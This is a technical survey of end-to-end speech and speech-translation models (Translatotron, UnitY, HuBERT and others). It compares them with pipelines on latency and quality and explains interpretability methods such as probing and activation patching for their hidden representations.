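# End-to-End Speech Models and the Interpretability of Their Internal Representations

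## From separate stages to one network: what is gained and what can no longer be read

For most of their history, voice assistants have been chains of separately trained programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a text model (today usually a large language model, or LLM) produces a reply, and a speech synthesiser turns the reply into audio. This design is called a pipeline or, in much of the literature, a cascade. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also built end-to-end models, which are single networks trained to go from input to final output without requiring a readable step in between. An end-to-end model that takes in audio and produces audio is called a speech-to-speech model.

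A single network can answer faster than a chain of separate stages, and it can respond to a speaker's tone as well as to the words. However, it need not produce any text between question and answer. A pipeline produces intermediate outputs, such as transcripts, that people can store and read. When the pipeline gives a bad answer, these outputs often show which stage went wrong. A single network's intermediate results are a very large set of numbers, and finding out what any of them represent takes research, known as interpretability.

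### One request through a pipeline

*No Need for a Lexicon?* (Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2017) tests recognisers at Google on voice searches such as "easy Metallica songs to play on the guitar". To process such a search, recognisers of the older design first cut the sound into short overlapping slices and measure each slice's energy in different frequency bands. An acoustic model then scores the slices against phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words ("knife" has three: n, ay and f). A pronunciation dictionary, which experts compile by hand, maps sequences of phonemes to words. A language model, much simpler than today's LLMs, assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Engineers train the acoustic and language models separately, on different data, and the recogniser searches for the sentence with the best combined score.

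The search also records lower-ranked sentences, usually in a word lattice. *Structured Language Modeling for Speech Recognition* describes the lattice as a graph whose nodes carry times and whose links carry words, each with an acoustic score and a language score. Lattices are compact because competing sentences share the parts on which they agree. They can also pass the recogniser's uncertainty on to the next stage, and *Neural Lattice-to-Sequence Models for Uncertain Inputs* (2017) uses them this way.

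An engineer can use this material to trace an error to its source. One of the systems that Sainath and colleagues tested predicted phonemes and relied on a separate dictionary and language model for the words, and it turned the request into "AZ Metallica songs". With such a system, the engineer can check the phoneme scores to see whether the network mistook the first vowel, and the dictionary to see whether it has a correct entry for "easy". If there is a lattice and it contains "easy", the scores on that link show how close the word came to being chosen. Each of these faults has its own repair, and the engineer can identify the fault without any theory of how neural networks work.

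Recognisers began to lose these layers before anyone removed the transcript. Sainath and colleagues compared the phoneme system with a network that spells out words letter by letter and needs no dictionary. With their stronger architecture, the spelling network had a word error rate of 8.0%, against 8.6% for the phoneme version. In a separate test on several dialects, the gap was much wider for Indian English, at 18.4% against 31.6%. The phoneme system, with its dictionary, still did better on rare names such as Ronkonkoma. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, explain the change more generally by noting that separately built components introduce their own errors, and that tuning each one does not necessarily improve the final transcript. They call the newer recognisers "end-to-end", which can be confusing because these models still produce a transcript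 and are often the first stage of a pipeline.

A pipeline of the 2020s therefore mostly leaves behind the transcript, the reply text and the audio. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2026) describes an automated hospital receptionist of this type. Its recogniser produces provisional transcripts while the caller is talking, then sends a final one to the language model. The model either writes a reply or requests a function call, such as a search for free appointments. The reply goes to the synthesiser one sentence at a time. Someone investigating a wrong booking can read the text the model received, the function it called and the words sent to the synthesiser.

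In such a system, the transcript is the only information about the caller's speech that reaches the language model, so the model does not receive any word missing from it. But the transcript does not show how the model got from the words to the reply. The recogniser and the language model are both neural networks, so a pipeline is readable only where one passes its output to the other.

### The same request through one network

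*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general design that covers most current models. An encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors. An adapter reshapes that sequence, and often shortens it, to fit a sequence model, which is often an existing text LLM. The sequence model generates its output one step at a time, and if the output is speech, a decoder turns it into a sound wave. At each layer and time step, the network holds a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the hidden representation at that point.

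Many of these models represent sound as speech tokens, discrete codes that stand for short stretches of audio and work like words in a vocabulary. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic tokens from codec tokens. Designers usually make phonetic tokens by clustering the hidden representations of a speech encoder and replacing each one with its cluster number. These tokens follow the sounds of the language fairly closely and drop much of what identifies the speaker. Codec tokens come from networks that compress audio, so they have to retain enough detail to rebuild the voice. They often come in layers, where the first code gives a coarse version of the sound and later codes add what the earlier ones missed.

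In a speech-to-speech model of this type, the Metallica request becomes a string of code numbers, then many layers of vectors, then more code numbers, then sound. The model produces no transcript for the operator to log. The operator can partly make up for this by running an ordinary recogniser on the incoming and outgoing audio and keeping the results, but such a transcript records a different system's interpretation of the speech. If the recogniser writes "easy" while the network replies with an alphabetical list of songs, the transcript will look correct but won't explain the reply.

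An operator with enough disk space can store hidden representations and speech tokens as easily as text, but interpreting them is harder. People wrote the entries in the pronunciation dictionary, whereas training produced the token codes and hidden vectors, and nobody assigned a meaning to code 417 or to the two-thousandth number in a vector. Anyone who wants to read them has to propose an interpretation and test it.

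How much readable text is lost depends on the model. A speech LLM takes in audio directly but answers in text, so the transcript disappears and the reply text remains. A speech-to-speech model may lose both, although many such models generate text tokens alongside their audio. Papers differ on which systems count as end-to-end. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) classifies dialogue systems by whether the core language model can directly understand and generate speech. It therefore counts Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM from Alibaba, as a cascade because its output is text. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tests the same model as an end-to-end system.

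Much of the research on the internal representations of speech models concerns speech LLMs, whose training rewards only the text of an answer. Training that also rewards the sound of the answer may produce a different internal structure. Findings about speech LLMs may therefore not apply to speech-to-speech models.

### Speed

Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the typical gap between speakers in conversation at about 200 ms, with the great majority of changes of speaker falling between an overlap of 100 ms and a gap of 500 ms. Preparing a word takes more than 600 ms, so people must plan their answers while the other person is still talking. Averages vary by language and by study. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports a comparison of answers to yes-or-no questions in ten spoken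 languages, with a mean gap of 208 ms and a range from about 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages with an average of 59 ms. Levinson and Torreira also note that gaps of 700 ms or more tend to accompany refusals and other unwelcome replies, so a slow voice assistant may come across as reluctant.

A pipeline in which each stage starts only after the previous one finishes cannot approach these figures. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with round numbers.

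| Stage | Each stage finishes before the next starts | Stages overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Language model | 800 ms (whole reply) | 300 ms (first sentence) |
| Synthesis | 400 ms (all the audio) | 200 ms (first audio) |
| Delay before the user hears anything | 1,600 ms | 900 ms |

The 700 ms saving comes from streaming, in which a stage passes on partial results while still working. The reply can start playing once its beginning is ready, and the rest arrives while the first sentence plays. Delays in deployed systems add up to a similar total. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) gives 150 to 300 ms for detecting the end of the user's speech and recognising the words, and 100 to 200 ms for synthesis. Adding its 500 ms target for the language model brings the total to 750 to 1,000 ms.

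Such sums can leave out a substantial wait. A turn-based system must detect when the user has finished, and Qiu and colleagues' design waits for 700 ms of silence before starting a reply. Their measured figure of 755 ms covers only the language model's first output (296 ms), the completion of a first sentence (143 ms) and the synthesis (316 ms). Even if the recogniser finishes during the silence, the caller would wait about 1,455 ms. Engineers can shorten the silence threshold, but the system will then cut off people who pause mid-sentence. In *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, Uberti and Malkani describe the same dilemma in OpenAI's earlier voice systems. Their solution was a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time and so needs no separate turn detector.

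A single network also removes the hand-overs between stages, and the reported gains in speed are large. *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) reports an average response time of 320 ms for the company's new end-to-end model. Its earlier voice mode, a pipeline of three models, averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. These figures do not isolate the effect of the architecture, because the language model changed too, and OpenAI described the new one as much faster at text as well. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) makes a closer comparison, between models of similar size on the same type of processor. The speech-to-speech model Qwen2.5-Omni produced its first token within about 40 ms for 90% of queries, while a pipeline of the recogniser Whisper and the LLM Qwen3 8B needed around 800 ms.

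Audio takes longer to arrive than the first token, however. Qiu and colleagues ran the same Qwen2.5-Omni on their own hardware and waited about 13 seconds for speech, because the part of the model that generates audio needed roughly two seconds of computing for each second of sound. *VocalNet-MDM* (2026) compares several end-to-end models and reports delays before the first chunk of audio ranging from 369 ms, for the fastest setting of its own model, to 1,371 ms for Kimi-Audio. About 226 of the 369 ms were spent turning the model's output into a sound wave, which a pipeline's synthesiser also has to do.

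In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the fastest complete end-to-end system, a cloud version of Qwen3-Omni, took 702 ms, only slightly less than their pipeline's 755 ms, although the pipeline figure excludes speech recognition. Merging the stages makes very short delays possible, but a carefully streamed pipeline can still be faster than a single network running on poorly optimised software.

### Quality and the acoustic surplus

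A transcript keeps the words but discards most of what else speech carries, known as paralinguistic information, such as emotion, emphasis and the speaker's identity. OpenAI gave this as a weakness of its earlier pipeline, in which GPT-4 received no information about tone, multiple speakers or background noise and could not produce laughter or singing. Ji and colleagues show how this loss can affect the content of an answer with the example of a user who says that their phone will not turn on. The user may be pleased about getting a new phone or upset about the old one, and the two call for different replies. Arora and colleagues add that errors compound in a pipeline because later stages have to work with the mistakes of earlier ones.

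Billa defines a quantity for what the transcript loses. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer to some task, such as naming the speaker's emotion. The mutual information I(A;Y) is the number of bits by which knowledge of A reduces uncertainty about Y. The acoustic surplus is the difference

ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y).

The surplus cannot be negative when the recogniser computes T from A alone. To see this, split the information that A and T jointly carry about Y in two ways, using the chain rule for mutual information:

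I(A,T;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(T;Y|A) = I(T;Y) + I(A;Y|T).

Someone who already has the audio learns nothing further about Y from a transcript computed from that audio, so I(T;Y|A) = 0. Rearranging the rest gives

ΔI = I(A;Y|T) ≥ 0,

because conditional mutual information is never negative. The surplus is thus exactly what the audio adds for someone who already has the transcript. The argument fails if T draws on anything besides the recording, for example if a human transcriber was in the room and marks a remark as a joke.

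Suppose a speaker says "great, another meeting" and is equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic. The speaker's intent, Y, then has 1 bit of uncertainty. The transcript is identical in both cases, so I(T;Y) = 0. If the tone of voice always reveals the intent, I(A;Y) = 1 and the surplus is 1 bit. If the tone indicates the right reading only nine times out of ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the surplus falls to about 0.53 bits. If the task is to name the topic of the sentence, an accurate transcript is normally enough and the surplus is close to zero.

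The size of the surplus depends on what the pipeline passes along. Ji and colleagues describe systems that add an emotion recogniser to the chain, including one in which the language model attaches style labels such as "cheerful" or "fast" to its reply for the synthesiser. If a pipeline adds a reliable label for sarcasm to the transcript, it recovers most of the missing bit in a form people can still read. However, designers have to decide in advance which properties of the voice to label.

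The surplus measures the information available in the audio. It depends on the recordings, the transcripts and the task, but not on the model. A network with full access to the sound may not use the tone of a voice at all, so researchers have to examine the network to learn whether it does. A good recogniser may also deliver the words in a form that is much easier to work with, so a pipeline can outperform a single network even where the surplus is positive. Billa found such cases in tests of emotion and sarcasm recognition.

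### Tools for reading hidden representations

The simplest tool is the linear probe. Researchers run many recordings through a network and store the hidden representation h at a chosen layer. They label each recording with a property, such as pitch or emotion, and fit a simple prediction

ŷ = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The network itself stays as it was. If the probe predicts the property well on new recordings, the property is linearly readable at that layer, and repeating the exercise at other layers shows where it appears and fades. (For categories such as emotions, the probe is a linear classifier instead.) Testing on new recordings is essential, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small set of labels by chance. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could work out the property for itself, and its success would then reveal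 little about how the network organises information.

The logit lens needs no training. At its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden representation by a matrix U, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies that final step to the hidden representation h of an earlier layer:

p = softmax(U · Norm(h)).

Norm is the model's final rescaling step, which Billa applies so that the vector has the scale that U normally receives, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the most probable tokens at the audio positions are the words of the request, the network has formed something like a transcript although nobody asked for one. Finding no words is less conclusive, since a middle layer may hold them in a form that the output layer cannot read. If a model's output vocabulary consists only of speech tokens, the lens returns code numbers,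 which must then be interpreted. Sparse autoencoders are another tool for reading a hidden representation, which they rewrite as a few active features from a large learned set.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden representations by copying values from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. Suppose the model replies with congratulations to the sincere version of "great, another meeting" and with sympathy to the sarcastic one. Researchers run the model on the sarcastic recording and store its hidden representations. They then run it on the sincere recording, but replace the vector at one layer and time step with the corresponding stored one. If the model now replies with sympathy, the copied vector carries information that the rest of the network uses.

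A score makes the effect comparable across layers. Let m measure how strongly the model favours the sympathetic reply, with m₀ for the sincere run, m₁ for the sarcastic run and mₚ for the patched run:

effect = (mₚ − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

A value of 0 means the copied vector made no difference, and a value of 1 means it reproduced the whole difference between the two recordings. The method is harder to apply to speech than to text because two recordings of the same sentence seldom have the same length and rhythm, so researchers have to align the recordings or copy a longer stretch.

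Activation steering adds a vector v to the hidden representation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. One common choice for v is the average hidden representation over sarcastic recordings minus the average over sincere ones. If adding v makes the model treat sincere remarks as sarcastic, that direction can influence the output. But a large α may push the representation far from anything real speech produces, so success at that strength does not show that the direction influences the output in ordinary use.

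### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe can recover a property perfectly from a hidden representation even when the network does not use that property to compute its answer. Suppose a toy network's hidden representation is a pair of numbers h = (s, e), where s encodes the words and e the emotion, and the remaining layers compute the reply from s alone. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the emotion without error, but patching in a different value of e never changes the reply. The same can happen in real networks. Layers in most modern designs add to their input instead of replacing it, so a feature of the sound can pass through the whole network without any later layer using it.

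Billa found something close to this in Ultravox, a speech LLM built on Meta's Llama. Linear probes predicted the energy of the voice (roughly, its loudness) almost as well from the last layer as from the first, with an R² of 0.83 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect prediction. Pitch was harder to predict but could still be predicted from the last layer, with an R² of 0.31 against 0.37 from the first. Billa then removed pitch and energy using concept erasure, which deletes the directions from which a probe can read a property. Accuracy at recognising emotion in natural speech fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It fell much more on tasks with synthetic voices, by about 16 points in a sentiment test. Billa suspects that the probe had picked up artefacts of the synthesis in those tasks, which makes the result for natural speech more informative.

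A failed probe is weak evidence too, because the network may encode the property in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses but later layers can still use. Interventions can also disturb more than researchers intend. When Billa erased pitch and energy from Qwen2-Audio, the words became harder to decode from its hidden representations, so the later drop in accuracy may be due as much to damaged word information as to the loss of pitch and energy.

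## Translatotron: direct speech translation that needed phonemes to learn

A conventional speech translation system transcribes speech in one language, translates the text and synthesises speech in the other. In *Direct speech-to-speech translation with a sequence-to-sequence model*, Jia, Weiss and colleagues (2019) presented Translatotron, a Google model that turns spoken Spanish into spoken English without producing text in between. An earlier direct model had worked only on a toy dataset with a 100-word vocabulary.

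The researchers expected a single network to offer the usual benefits, such as speed and the chance to keep the speaker's voice, and to make it easier to carry over names that need no translation. However, the network learned to translate only when they also trained it to predict phonemes.

### From Spanish sound to English sound

Translatotron's input is a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that records how much energy a sound has in each frequency band at each moment. An encoder turns the Spanish spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, called hidden representations. Its eight layers are LSTMs, an older type of network that works through a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Each layer runs in both directions, so every vector can reflect what comes before and after it.

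A decoder then generates the English spectrogram, two short frames at a time. Spanish and English often put words in different orders, so the decoder needs a way to find the relevant stretch of Spanish at each step. It uses attention, which takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors h₁, h₂ and so on:

c(t) = Σᵢ a(t,i) · hᵢ.

At each output step t, the network computes the weights a(t,i) by comparing the decoder's current state with each hᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If the next English sound belongs to "tickets", large weights should fall on the part of the recording containing the corresponding Spanish word. Nobody supplies this alignment, so the network has to learn it from pairs of recordings. A separate program called a vocoder then turns the English spectrogram into a sound wave.

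Two smaller decoders take part only in training. One predicts the phonemes of the Spanish input and the other the phonemes of the English translation, each with its own attention. Their errors add to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = L(spectrogram) + λ · [L(Spanish phonemes) + L(English phonemes)],

where λ sets how much the phonemes count. All three decoders read from the same encoder, so the phoneme errors change the encoder's hidden representations and the spectrogram decoder can benefit. Once training is over, the phoneme decoders are no longer needed and the researchers leave them out.

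The researchers also used text to produce the English recordings for the main experiments, synthesising them from written translations in a single female voice. Translatotron runs without text, but its phoneme targets and the speech it learned to imitate both came from text.

### Scoring speech with a text metric

The usual score for machine translation is BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an output shares with human reference translations. If p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares for sequences of two, three and four words, then

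BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for outputs that are shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "I want to buy two tickets" and a system produces "I want to buy two passages". The four shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which multiply to 1/3, and the score is about 76. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.

BLEU is computed on text, so Jia and colleagues ran a speech recogniser on Translatotron's audio and scored the transcript. They describe the result as a lower bound on translation quality because the recogniser adds its own mistakes. If the model correctly says "tickets" and the recogniser transcribes it as "thickets", the score is again 76, although the translation is perfect. The bound is only approximate, since a recogniser that favours common phrases may also transcribe a slurred word as the right one.

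The choice of recogniser can affect BLEU scores more than the differences between systems do. *Translatotron 2* (Jia, Ramanovich and colleagues, 2022) rescored the 2019 paper's pipeline with a newer recogniser, and the pipeline's BLEU score on one dataset rose from 48.7 to 58.8. BLEU scores for speech are therefore comparable only within one evaluation.

### What the phoneme losses contributed

The 2019 experiments used the Conversational dataset, which has 979,000 pairs of sentences that people read aloud, and the Fisher dataset, which has about 120,000 pairs from Spanish telephone calls. The baseline used one model to translate Spanish speech directly into English text and another to synthesise the speech. Fisher scores use four reference translations per sentence and Conversational scores use only one, so the columns below are not comparable.

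| System | Conversational (BLEU) | Fisher test set (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Translatotron, no phoneme losses | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Spanish phonemes only | 42.2 | 7.2 |
| English phonemes only | 42.6 | 20.8 |
| Both | 42.7 | 25.6 |
| Both, with encoder pretraining | not reported | 31.1 |
| Pipeline baseline | 48.7 | 41.4 |
| Synthetic reference speech | 74.7 | 85.3 |

Without the phoneme losses, the model could translate common words such as "hola", but it failed on most full sentences. It still produced plausible speech sounds in the right voice, but often as nonsense syllables unrelated to the input. Jia and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn attention, meaning that the decoder learned what English sounds like but not which part of the Spanish input to use.

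On the larger dataset, either set of phonemes was enough to fix this. On Fisher, the Spanish phonemes alone helped little, even though they push the encoder to represent the input words. Pretraining the lower six encoder layers on speech-to-text translation, which again relied on written translations, added another 5.5 points. The best direct model still reached only about three quarters of the pipeline's score on Fisher.

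### What the phoneme decoders would show if they kept running

An operator could leave the phoneme decoders switched on and store their output. On the Conversational test set, the Spanish decoder had a phoneme error rate of 5.1% and the English one 20.8%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes divided by the number of phonemes in the reference. The English figure probably overstates the decoder's errors, because a valid alternative translation, such as "purchase" for "buy", counts as several errors.

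The Spanish phonemes would be a fairly good record of which input words were available in the encoder. If they were correct and the English audio was wrong, an engineer would have some reason to look for the fault later in the model. But correct phonemes, like any successful probe result, would not prove that the spectrogram decoder used those words. The phoneme decoders are also more powerful than linear probes, so the English phoneme decoder may do some of the translation itself.

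The English phonemes would be a less reliable record of the audio because the spectrogram decoder never receives them and has its own weights and attention. Each decoder builds on its own earlier output, so one might start a sentence with "I want" and the other with "I'd like", and the two could then diverge further. On Fisher, the researchers also reduced λ from 0.3 to 0.001 during training, so by the end training did very little to keep the phoneme decoders accurate as the encoder changed.

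Jia and colleagues did not measure how often the phonemes and the audio disagreed. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation With Discrete Units* for a later model from Meta, whose auxiliary decoder wrote the English translation in letters. They compared this text with a recogniser's transcript of the model's audio and found a character error rate of 30.3%. The text was therefore a poor record of what the model had said, though some of it may have been a good translation. A different text decoder, attached to the layers that generate the speech, had an error rate of 4.5%. Both figures include the recogniser's own mistakes.

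### Diagnosing "Guillermo"

In one Fisher example from the 2019 paper, the pipeline changed the name "Guillermo" to "William", while Translatotron kept the Spanish name. The recogniser used for scoring then transcribed Translatotron's "Guillermo" as "of the ermo".

An engineer can read the English text that passes between the pipeline's two stages. If it contains "William", the translation model produced the English form and the synthesiser only read it out. The text does not show whether the translation model identified the Spanish name correctly, because this baseline, unlike a pipeline with a separate recogniser, has no Spanish transcript.

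For Translatotron, the only text is the outside recogniser's transcript, "of the ermo", which looks like a garbled translation. Someone has to listen to the audio to discover that it contains the name and that the recogniser made the mistake. The BLEU score still counts three wrong words against the model.

Listening to the output does not explain why Translatotron kept the name "Guillermo" instead of changing it to "William". Jia and colleagues suggest that the model may be biased towards reconstructing its input, and some of its other outputs fit this idea. It copied a hesitation ("eh") that the pipeline dropped, pronounced "Dan" with a Spanish vowel, and chose "passages" where "tickets" was correct, apparently because "passages" resembles the Spanish word. The researchers left a detailed analysis to future work, so the bias remains a guess based on a few outputs. The phoneme decoders could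 have provided a first check. If the English one had produced "William" while the audio contained "Guillermo", the two decoders would have handled the name differently even though both read from the same encoder.

### Translatotron 2: phonemes return to the running model

Translatotron 2 makes the English phoneme decoder a working part of the model. The decoder controls the only attention module, which therefore aligns the Spanish speech with a short sequence of phonemes rather than a long spectrogram. For each phoneme, a synthesiser receives the decoder's hidden representation and the information attention has gathered from the Spanish audio. The synthesiser predicts how long the phoneme should last and generates the matching stretch of spectrogram.

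With the same recogniser for all systems, the new model scored 42.4 on Fisher, 15.5 points more than the original Translatotron's 26.9, while the pipeline scored 43.3. Training on additional examples made by joining two recordings raised the new model's score to 42.9. On Conversational it scored 55.6, compared with 50.4 for the original and 58.8 for the pipeline. When Jia and colleagues replaced individual components with older or simpler ones, each replacement lowered the score by less than two points. They conclude that most of the gain came from the new arrangement of the parts.

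This arrangement also makes the model easier to interpret. It has to generate English phonemes in order to run, so an operator can log them without extra computation, and they come from the decoder that guides the speech. However, the synthesiser receives the attention output and the hidden representation from just before each phoneme is chosen, rather than the phonemes themselves, and that representation may carry other information. The logged phonemes are therefore likely to match the audio more closely than those of the first model, but a match is not guaranteed. They also cover only the English side, so they cannot show how the model interpreted the Spanish.

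The two versions also differ in how they keep the speaker's voice. The first used a separate network that summarised a voice recording as a short vector. Listeners rated the similarity between the translated and original voices at only 1.85 out of 5, partly because the model had learned from English voices and then had to work with Spanish ones. Translatotron 2 has no such network. Instead, the researchers used a voice-cloning synthesiser to give both sides of each training pair the same voice. Translatotron 2's similarity rating was 2.33, close to the 2.55 of the synthetic training speech.

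The researchers chose this method partly to prevent misuse, since the first version could imitate anyone from a recording. But the change also removed a part that engineers could inspect or replace. Translatotron 2 mixes information about the voice with everything else in its hidden representations.

### Speech units with text from the same pass

Lee and colleagues replaced the spectrogram with phonetic tokens they call discrete units. The units come from HuBERT, a speech encoder trained without transcripts, and each 20 ms of English speech becomes one of 100 units. The translation model predicts these units, and a vocoder turns them into sound.

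Their best version scored 39.9 on Fisher, against 33.2 for their rebuilt Translatotron with newer components. Predicting units instead of spectrograms accounted for 1.2 points of the gain. Merging runs of the same unit into one, which shortens the sequence, added 4.1, and a wider search for the most probable sequence added 1.4. The final model nearly matched a two-stage pipeline, which scored 40.2, and ran 1.5 times as fast. A three-stage pipeline scored higher, at 43.9.

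This model can write out its translation while it generates the speech. The text decoder reads from the third of the six layers that produce the units, so text and speech share much of their computation, which explains the low error rate of 4.5% against the audio. However, the last three layers process only the speech, so they could still introduce a mistake that the text does not show.

When Lee and colleagues rebuilt Translatotron, they also found that letters were a better training aid than phonemes. Using letters instead of phonemes as the targets of the auxiliary decoders raised its score from 26.2 to 33.2.

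### UnitY: text first, then speech

UnitY, another model from Meta (Inaguma, Popuri and colleagues, 2022), goes further and completes the text before it starts on the speech. A text decoder first searches for the most probable English sentence, built from pieces of words. A small encoder then adapts the decoder's hidden representations for that sentence, and a unit decoder turns them into speech units. The researchers gave the unit decoder no direct access to the Spanish audio, to keep the text and speech consistent, and they do not expect it to correct translation errors from the first pass.

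This is close to a pipeline in readability. If the English text contains a wrong word, the audio probably will too, and the error comes from the first pass. Researchers disagree on whether such a model still counts as direct. Inaguma and colleagues call it direct because all its parts except the vocoder train together, whereas Lee and colleagues reserve the term for models without intermediate text.

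Producing text first also improved the results. UnitY scored 2.5 to 4.2 points higher than a model that predicts units in one pass, and generated its output 2.83 times as fast. Text is much shorter than a sequence of units, so a careful search over it takes less computation, and the text decoder can learn from large amounts of ordinary writing. In a test on several types of Spanish and English speech, UnitY beat a three-stage pipeline in both directions (34.7 against 33.8 into Spanish, and 33.9 against 32.5 into English). A two-stage pipeline scored slightly higher than UnitY, with 34.9 into Spanish and 34.6 into English.

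The text can nevertheless look fine when the speech does not. Inaguma and colleagues removed the small encoder between the two decoders and scored the text and the audio separately. The text score barely moved, from 38.3 to 38.1, but the audio score fell from 33.2 to 30.7. In a variant that generates spectrograms, the text score went from 35.0 to 34.9, while the audio score fell from 30.8 to 25.0. The hidden representations that pass between the decoders can also carry more than the words. Giving the unit decoder direct access to the encoder's output brought no improvement, and the researchers suggest this is because the text decoder had already extracted the useful acoustic information.

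### Translation without any text

UnitY cannot translate into a language that has no writing system, because its first pass learns from text. Direct models are attractive for such languages, and Lee and colleagues tested whether their model could learn without transcripts. With no auxiliary task, it scored 7.4 on Fisher. The output contained meaningful English but did not reflect the Spanish, and most of its matches with the reference were common function words. The failure resembles that of the first Translatotron, in that the decoder had learned the patterns of the target language but not how to attend to the input.

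The researchers then also turned the Spanish speech into units and trained an auxiliary decoder to predict them. The score rose to 31.8, only 1.4 points below their rebuilt Translatotron, which used text in both languages. A discrete description of the input speech was therefore enough to help the model learn attention without phonemes or letters, even though the HuBERT model that supplied the units was trained on English.

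The experiment only simulates an unwritten language. The researchers withheld the transcripts from the translation model, but a synthesiser had produced the English training speech from written translations, in one clear voice. Real recordings in an unwritten language would vary much more.

An operator of such a model can read only strings of units. If the language has no standard spelling, the operator also can't run an outside recogniser on the audio or compute BLEU in the usual way. Checking a translation would require a person who speaks both languages, or a linguist who can transcribe the speech phonetically.

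### How direct translation compares with pipelines in 2025

By the early 2020s, direct translation from speech to text had caught up with pipelines in several evaluations. Strong LLMs then made the translation stage of pipelines much better. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems on 13 language pairs. Twelve were pipelines of a recogniser and an LLM, six were speech LLMs, and four were direct models without an LLM. All 22 produce text, so the study does not test the quality of translated speech.

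Pipelines were the most reliable overall, but the best speech LLMs, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in several settings. Direct models without an LLM generally did worse than both. On average, human raters scored the best pipeline they judged at 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral at 80.4 and the direct model Seamless at 78.3. But the order varied by language, and each language pair had only 60 items. The raters marked ten omissions in Voxtral's translations and six in the pipeline's. Omissions are hard to notice for a user who does not know the source language, but a transcript makes them easier to find.

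These averages reflect both the architecture and the quality of the LLM, so Papi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Omni with pipelines built on Qwen3, from the same LLM family. On clean speech, Qwen3-Omni scored 1.0 to 3.6 points higher than the pipeline with Whisper as its recogniser. The scores come from an automatic quality scale on which people agree with a two-point difference about 90% of the time. With other recognisers, the pipeline was sometimes ahead by about half a point. Qwen3-Omni had additional speech training, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the architecture, but it suggests that removing the transcript no longer has to reduce translation quality.

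Background noise favoured the speech LLMs, five of which held up as well as or better than the pipelines. The researchers inspected the pipelines' output and found that the recognisers often invented text in noisy conditions. The pipeline's LLM had no access to the audio, so it translated the invented text or made it worse. On emotional speech, however, the pipelines were more stable than every speech LLM except Qwen3-Omni, even though the pipelines' LLMs received no information about the tone of voice.

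Engineers can also test a pipeline by replacing one component, which requires no access to hidden representations. Many of the systems translated sentences about women less accurately than sentences about men, for example by giving a female developer a masculine job title. When Papi and colleagues kept the recogniser but replaced Gemma 3, a general-purpose LLM, with Tower+, which specialises in translation, the gap shrank considerably. This suggests that the LLM was the main source of the bias. An engineer cannot replace the LLM inside a speech LLM this way, because the model's other parts were trained to work with that particular LLM.

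## HuBERT and Whisper: reading the layers of speech encoders

The speech units in Lee and colleagues' translation model came from HuBERT, and Papi and colleagues used Whisper as a recogniser in some of their pipelines. HuBERT learns from audio alone, while Whisper learns from audio paired with transcripts. Developers reuse the encoders of both in larger models. In the speech LLM Qwen2-Audio, for example, the language model gets its information about the sound from Whisper's encoder, so it cannot obtain a speaker's tone if the encoder drops it.

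### How HuBERT learns from unlabelled speech

A language model can learn by predicting missing words because text is already divided into words from a known vocabulary. Speech has no ready-made vocabulary of sounds, and nothing in the signal marks where one sound ends and the next begins. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte et al., 2021) therefore uses a simple clustering algorithm to create labels before the network is trained.

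HuBERT's first training labels come from 39 numbers, called MFCCs, that summarise the frequencies in each short frame of audio and how they are changing. The k-means algorithm sorts the frames from 960 hours of audiobooks into 100 groups with similar MFCCs, and each frame's group becomes its label. These labels are crude, but consistency matters more than correctness, because the network can learn which labels tend to follow one another if similar sounds usually get the same label.

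HuBERT itself receives the raw sound wave, and its lowest layers produce one vector for every 20 ms. Training replaces spans of ten vectors, or 200 ms of sound, with a placeholder. The remaining layers then predict the labels of the hidden frames from the rest of the recording. The quantity to minimise is

L = −Σ log p(zₜ | X̃), summed over the hidden frames t,

where zₜ is the label of frame t and X̃ is the recording with its gaps. If a gap covers the middle of "tickets" in "two tickets", the network can predict the labels well only if it identifies the surrounding sounds and has learned how English words usually continue.

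Hsu and colleagues also tried scoring the network only on the visible frames. It learned little more than to imitate the clustering, and a recogniser built on it had a word error rate of 96.4%. Scoring it only on the hidden frames lowered the rate to 17.9%.

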